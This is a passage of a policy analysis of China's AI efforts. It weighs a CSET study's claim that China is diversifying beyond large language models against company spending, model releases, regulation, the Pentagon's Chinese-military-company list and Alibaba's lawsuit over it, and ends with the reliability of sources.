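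Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its data covered China less well. RAND found that US models received 93% of the world's visits to language-model websites in August 2025. Website visits probably undercount Chinese use, because many people in China use AI inside apps such as WeChat. Tencent's WorkBuddy, which had over 10 million daily users a year later, would barely have shown up in either count.

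Zilan Qian complains that people mistake China's other strengths for a place at the frontier. They can just as easily mistake a plan to put AI in every factory for proof that the factories have it.

### What Hannas and colleagues collected

Hannas and colleagues gathered three kinds of evidence for a Chinese portfolio: public statements by leading scientists, government documents, and research papers.

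The study quotes ten senior scientists, whose statements vary more than its title suggests. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, rejects the large-model route, comparing China's language models to a climb up Everest when the goal is the moon. Zeng Yi, who builds brain-like networks at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thinks truly meaningful AI must copy the structure of the brain. But five of the ten treat large models as part of the answer. Tang Jie thinks scaling laws still have "a long way to go" and wants to give models a body and add ideas from biology. Huang Tiejun, the founder of BAAI, also expects scaling to keep working and would combine it with brain-inspired methods and robots. Few researchers at US labs would dispute that scaling needs something added to it.

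The government documents are better evidence of intent. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures on general AI that called for exploring "new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied systems. The other four items in the technology section dealt with large models. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China should pursue general AI in multiple ways. A month later Haidian, the Beijing district where many AI companies are based, published a three-year plan for embodied AI.

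The team searched in Chinese and English for papers published since 2021, with mainly Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models. The searches produced 78 documents. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and a specialist reviewed the other 63. The study lists 24 of those 63 as examples of research on the weaknesses of language models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent's AI Lab had papers in the collection.

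The list shows that Chinese researchers study these weaknesses, but it is weak evidence that they are looking for another route. Judging by the titles, about seven of the 24 propose something other than a better language model:

- three on spiking neural networks, which imitate the timed pulses of brain cells;
- two from Zhu's group on other ways of learning;
- one on an agent that acts in three-dimensional spaces;
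- one on a chip that computes with light.

Most of the other 17 papers test, survey, adapt or apply language models. They include a survey of the models' made-up answers and a method for fine-tuning models efficiently. Zhu is an author of six of the 24 papers.

The method also cannot show how common such research is. The team searched for papers that discuss general AI and language models together, so it was bound to find some. Plenty of researchers in the United States also criticise language models. To support the claim that China's effort is more diverse than America's, the study would need the share of AI papers on alternatives in each country, and it gives neither. It also counts statements and papers, not money.

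Judging by the known figures, far more money probably goes to scaling than to its alternatives. Alibaba and Tencent together had capital expenditure of about 132 billion yuan, or roughly $18 billion, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while Zhu reportedly received several hundred million dollars over five years. Most of the capital expenditure is the companies' own money, so the state can afford to spend more of its research budget on alternatives. This would be a sensible division of labour, whether or not anyone planned it.

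Hannas and colleagues compare the possible result with solar panels. Chinese officials decided early this century to lead the industry, and China now makes at least 75% of the world's panels. The comparison is loose because solar panels already worked in 2000 and needed to become cheaper, whereas nobody has yet shown that a brain-inspired system or an agent like Tong Tong can do most of what language models do.

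The study's technical judgements have also dated quickly. It appeared in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. According to the study, step-by-step reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1, improved results without solving the underlying lack of a "reasoning engine". By the end of that year, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 were even more striking. If these models do lack such an engine, that has not stopped them from reasoning well. The advice to fund several approaches could still be right, because it protects against the favoured approach failing.

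### What the companies say and do

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all plan to train larger language models, so none of them appears to regard such models as a dead end. Their publications also suggest this. Baidu's technical report on ERNIE 5.0 and the paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on its new architecture are both about getting more from large models with less computing.

Companies publish selectively, so outsiders often know least about the largest models. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent, for example, disclosed enough to estimate the training compute of Qwen4-Max or Hy4 preview.

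Tencent's hiring best fits the scaling interpretation, since the company recruited specialists in training infrastructure and reinforcement learning from ByteDance. Tencent also broke up its AI Lab in March 2026. The lab was one of the company laboratories in the CSET collection, so at least one of the places where Hannas and colleagues found a wider range of research no longer exists in the same form.

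Spending is harder to interpret, because the same data centre can both train models and run office agents. How a company allocates its chips is more revealing. Tencent's president ranked training ahead of WorkBuddy, but Lin Junyang said that Chinese labs used most of their computing power to serve customers. So companies may rank training first and still use more of their chips to serve customers.

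Baidu argues most explicitly for the diffusion of AI into applications. Luong quotes its chief executive, Robin Li, as saying that China probably cannot match what Google and OpenAI invest in training, "but we are closer to the applications". Baidu's accounts do not yet support this, since its recent AI growth has come from infrastructure.

A comparison of training runs shows how limited the Chinese version of scaling still was in 2025. Luong lists xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, about a thirty-third as much. Alibaba never published Qwen3-Max's active parameters, but that estimate and its 36 trillion training tokens imply a figure:

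1.5 × 10^25 / (6 × 36 × 10^12) ≈ 69 billion

That is close to the 71 billion of Qwen4-Max, which came out 14 months later. Alibaba has more than doubled the total size of its largest model since Qwen3-Max, but the computation per token has probably changed very little.

### Safety, values and control

Hannas and colleagues think the Chinese state has another reason to fund alternatives. Nobody can fully inspect the inner workings of a large language model, so its answers are hard to censor. An agent with an explicit set of values, like the one Zhu proposes, might be easier to keep within the Communist Party's limits. Zhu argues that AI must understand human values before people can safely use it in work that matters to the economy and the public.

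The study's account of the state's motive is an inference from Zhu's statements and from the government's early concern with the safety of language models. But Luong warns that Chinese language models may already censor topics to satisfy domestic rules, which would weaken the inference because it would mean the state can constrain them without a new kind of AI. Such constraints can fail, but so could values that an agent learned from people's preferences.

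Chinese regulators are also working on the risks of the models that companies release. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most influential AI regulator, published a framework for technical standards that emphasised the risks of open-source models. The concern is reasonable, since a developer cannot recall published weights. The US standards agency NIST found DeepSeek's open models more susceptible to security risks than comparable American ones. Alibaba advertised stronger cyber safeguards when it launched Qwen4-Max, but a launch announcement is much weaker assurance than tests by outsiders.

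### The Pentagon's list

The US government also alleges that all three companies have military ties. Under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, the Pentagon must publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. It added Tencent in January 2025. It added Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026, in a version that named 188 entities, according to WTOP News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

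The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives its grounds for designating Tencent in one sentence and its grounds for designating Alibaba and Baidu in two sentences each. The relevant Chinese bodies are SASAC, the commission that oversees state-owned companies, and MIIT, the ministry that regulates industry and telecoms.

| Company | Pentagon's stated grounds | Company's response | Latest known status |
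|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | indirectly affiliated with the People's Liberation Army | said it would challenge the listing and has sought removal | on the list, June 2026 |
| Alibaba | indirectly affiliated with SASAC; affiliated with MIIT | denied military ties and sued | on the list, lawsuit continuing, November 2026 |
| Baidu | indirectly affiliated with SASAC; affiliated with MIIT | denied the claim and said it would use all available options | on the list, June 2026 |

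The notice also calls Alibaba and Baidu "military-civil fusion" contributors, a reference to China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The only stated basis is their affiliation with MIIT, so the dispute is largely about what "affiliated" means. Alibaba argued in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate." It told the court that it has no relationship with SASAC, holds no military licence and deals with MIIT only because every company operating in China must, including American ones.

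Baidu (2026) denied being a military company or a contributor to military-civil fusion, and said the Pentagon's listing would not affect its business. The listing is not a formal sanction, but it bars the Pentagon from contracting with the company and, from 2027, from buying its products through others. Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* adds that companies on the list have often faced tougher restrictions later.

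A separate law stops the Pentagon from contracting with any firm whose lobbyists also represent a listed company. Alibaba argued that it would lose the advocates it needed to fight the listing. On 26 October a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The order leaves Alibaba on the list and covers only firms that share its lobbyists. The ban still applies to lobbyists for the other listed companies, according to The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026).

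Companies that have sued over the Pentagon's blacklist have had mixed results. The Chinese drone maker DJI lost its case in 2025 and is appealing. But Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist* reports that the phone maker Xiaomi and a chip-equipment maker both got off the list by suing. The closest parallel to Alibaba is WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company that the Pentagon also added in June, for alleged indirect links to the army, the defence industry regulator and SASAC. In August a judge found the evidence insufficient, according to Mint's *What is WuXi AppTec?*, and in November the Pentagon removed the company.

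Zhang (2026), in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, written for the Chinese state-run Global Times, presents the case as proof that the allegations have no factual basis. But the article quotes the official notice as removing the company "without prejudice to relisting", so the Pentagon may still put WuXi AppTec back on the list. A court's finding that the published evidence is too thin doesn't show that the alleged links don't exist.

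Politics seems to affect the timing. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon posted a version naming Alibaba and Baidu in February 2026 and withdrew it within minutes without explanation. The June version came less than a month after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called it "a post-summit reality check".

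The list is almost no help in identifying research priorities. An indirect affiliation with the army could mean a joint laboratory or a distant shareholder, and readers can't tell which from the notice. The list also covers only businesses that operate in the United States, so it can't be used to judge the military links of an institute such as BIGAI.

### How far to trust these reports

Translation alone can change the apparent aim of Chinese policy. Translators render 通用人工智能, a phrase used throughout the official documents, as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Hannas and colleagues take it to mean AI that matches or exceeds most human cognitive skills. Luong takes it to mean broadly capable AI, useful for goals such as higher factory output, which need not equal human intelligence. On Hannas and colleagues'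 reading, the draft Five-Year Plan commits China to a race, while on Luong's it is industrial policy. The word 安全 is similarly ambiguous, since it means both "safety" and "security".

Counts of open models depend just as much on definitions. Epoch AI's database had 337 Chinese open models and 622 American ones by the end of 2025. The Chinese government had claimed in July that China was ahead, with 1,509 models. Luong explains that some trackers count every adapted version as a new model, which favours countries whose developers adapt many models. Luong also quotes an American investor's rough estimate, not a survey finding, that 80% of US startups use Chinese base models.

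Reports on this subject go out of date within months. *Two Loops* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that spending by China's main cloud companies would stay flat in 2026, at under $40 billion. Alibaba and Tencent spent nearly half that in one quarter. Luong also wrote that China had gone "all in" on open source, but Alibaba has since kept Qwen4-Max closed.

Most of the people making these claims have something to gain. Zhu and Zeng run institutes that depend on public money for alternatives to language models. Wu sells computing power. The CSET study's lead author, William Hannas, used to be the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and the study recommends that the US government monitor open sources on Chinese technology more closely. Their conclusions deserve more checking than the documents they quote, but their interests are no reason to dismiss their evidence.

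Admissions that go against the speaker's interest are more reliable. Tang Jie co-founded a company that sells large models, but says that scaling alone won't guarantee general AI. Li concedes that Chinese companies probably can't match American investment in training, and the Hunyuan team concedes that its models are well behind the best closed ones. Companies' financial accounts are also fairly good evidence, because auditors check them and investors can sue over false ones, but they don't separate the cost of training models from the cost of running them.
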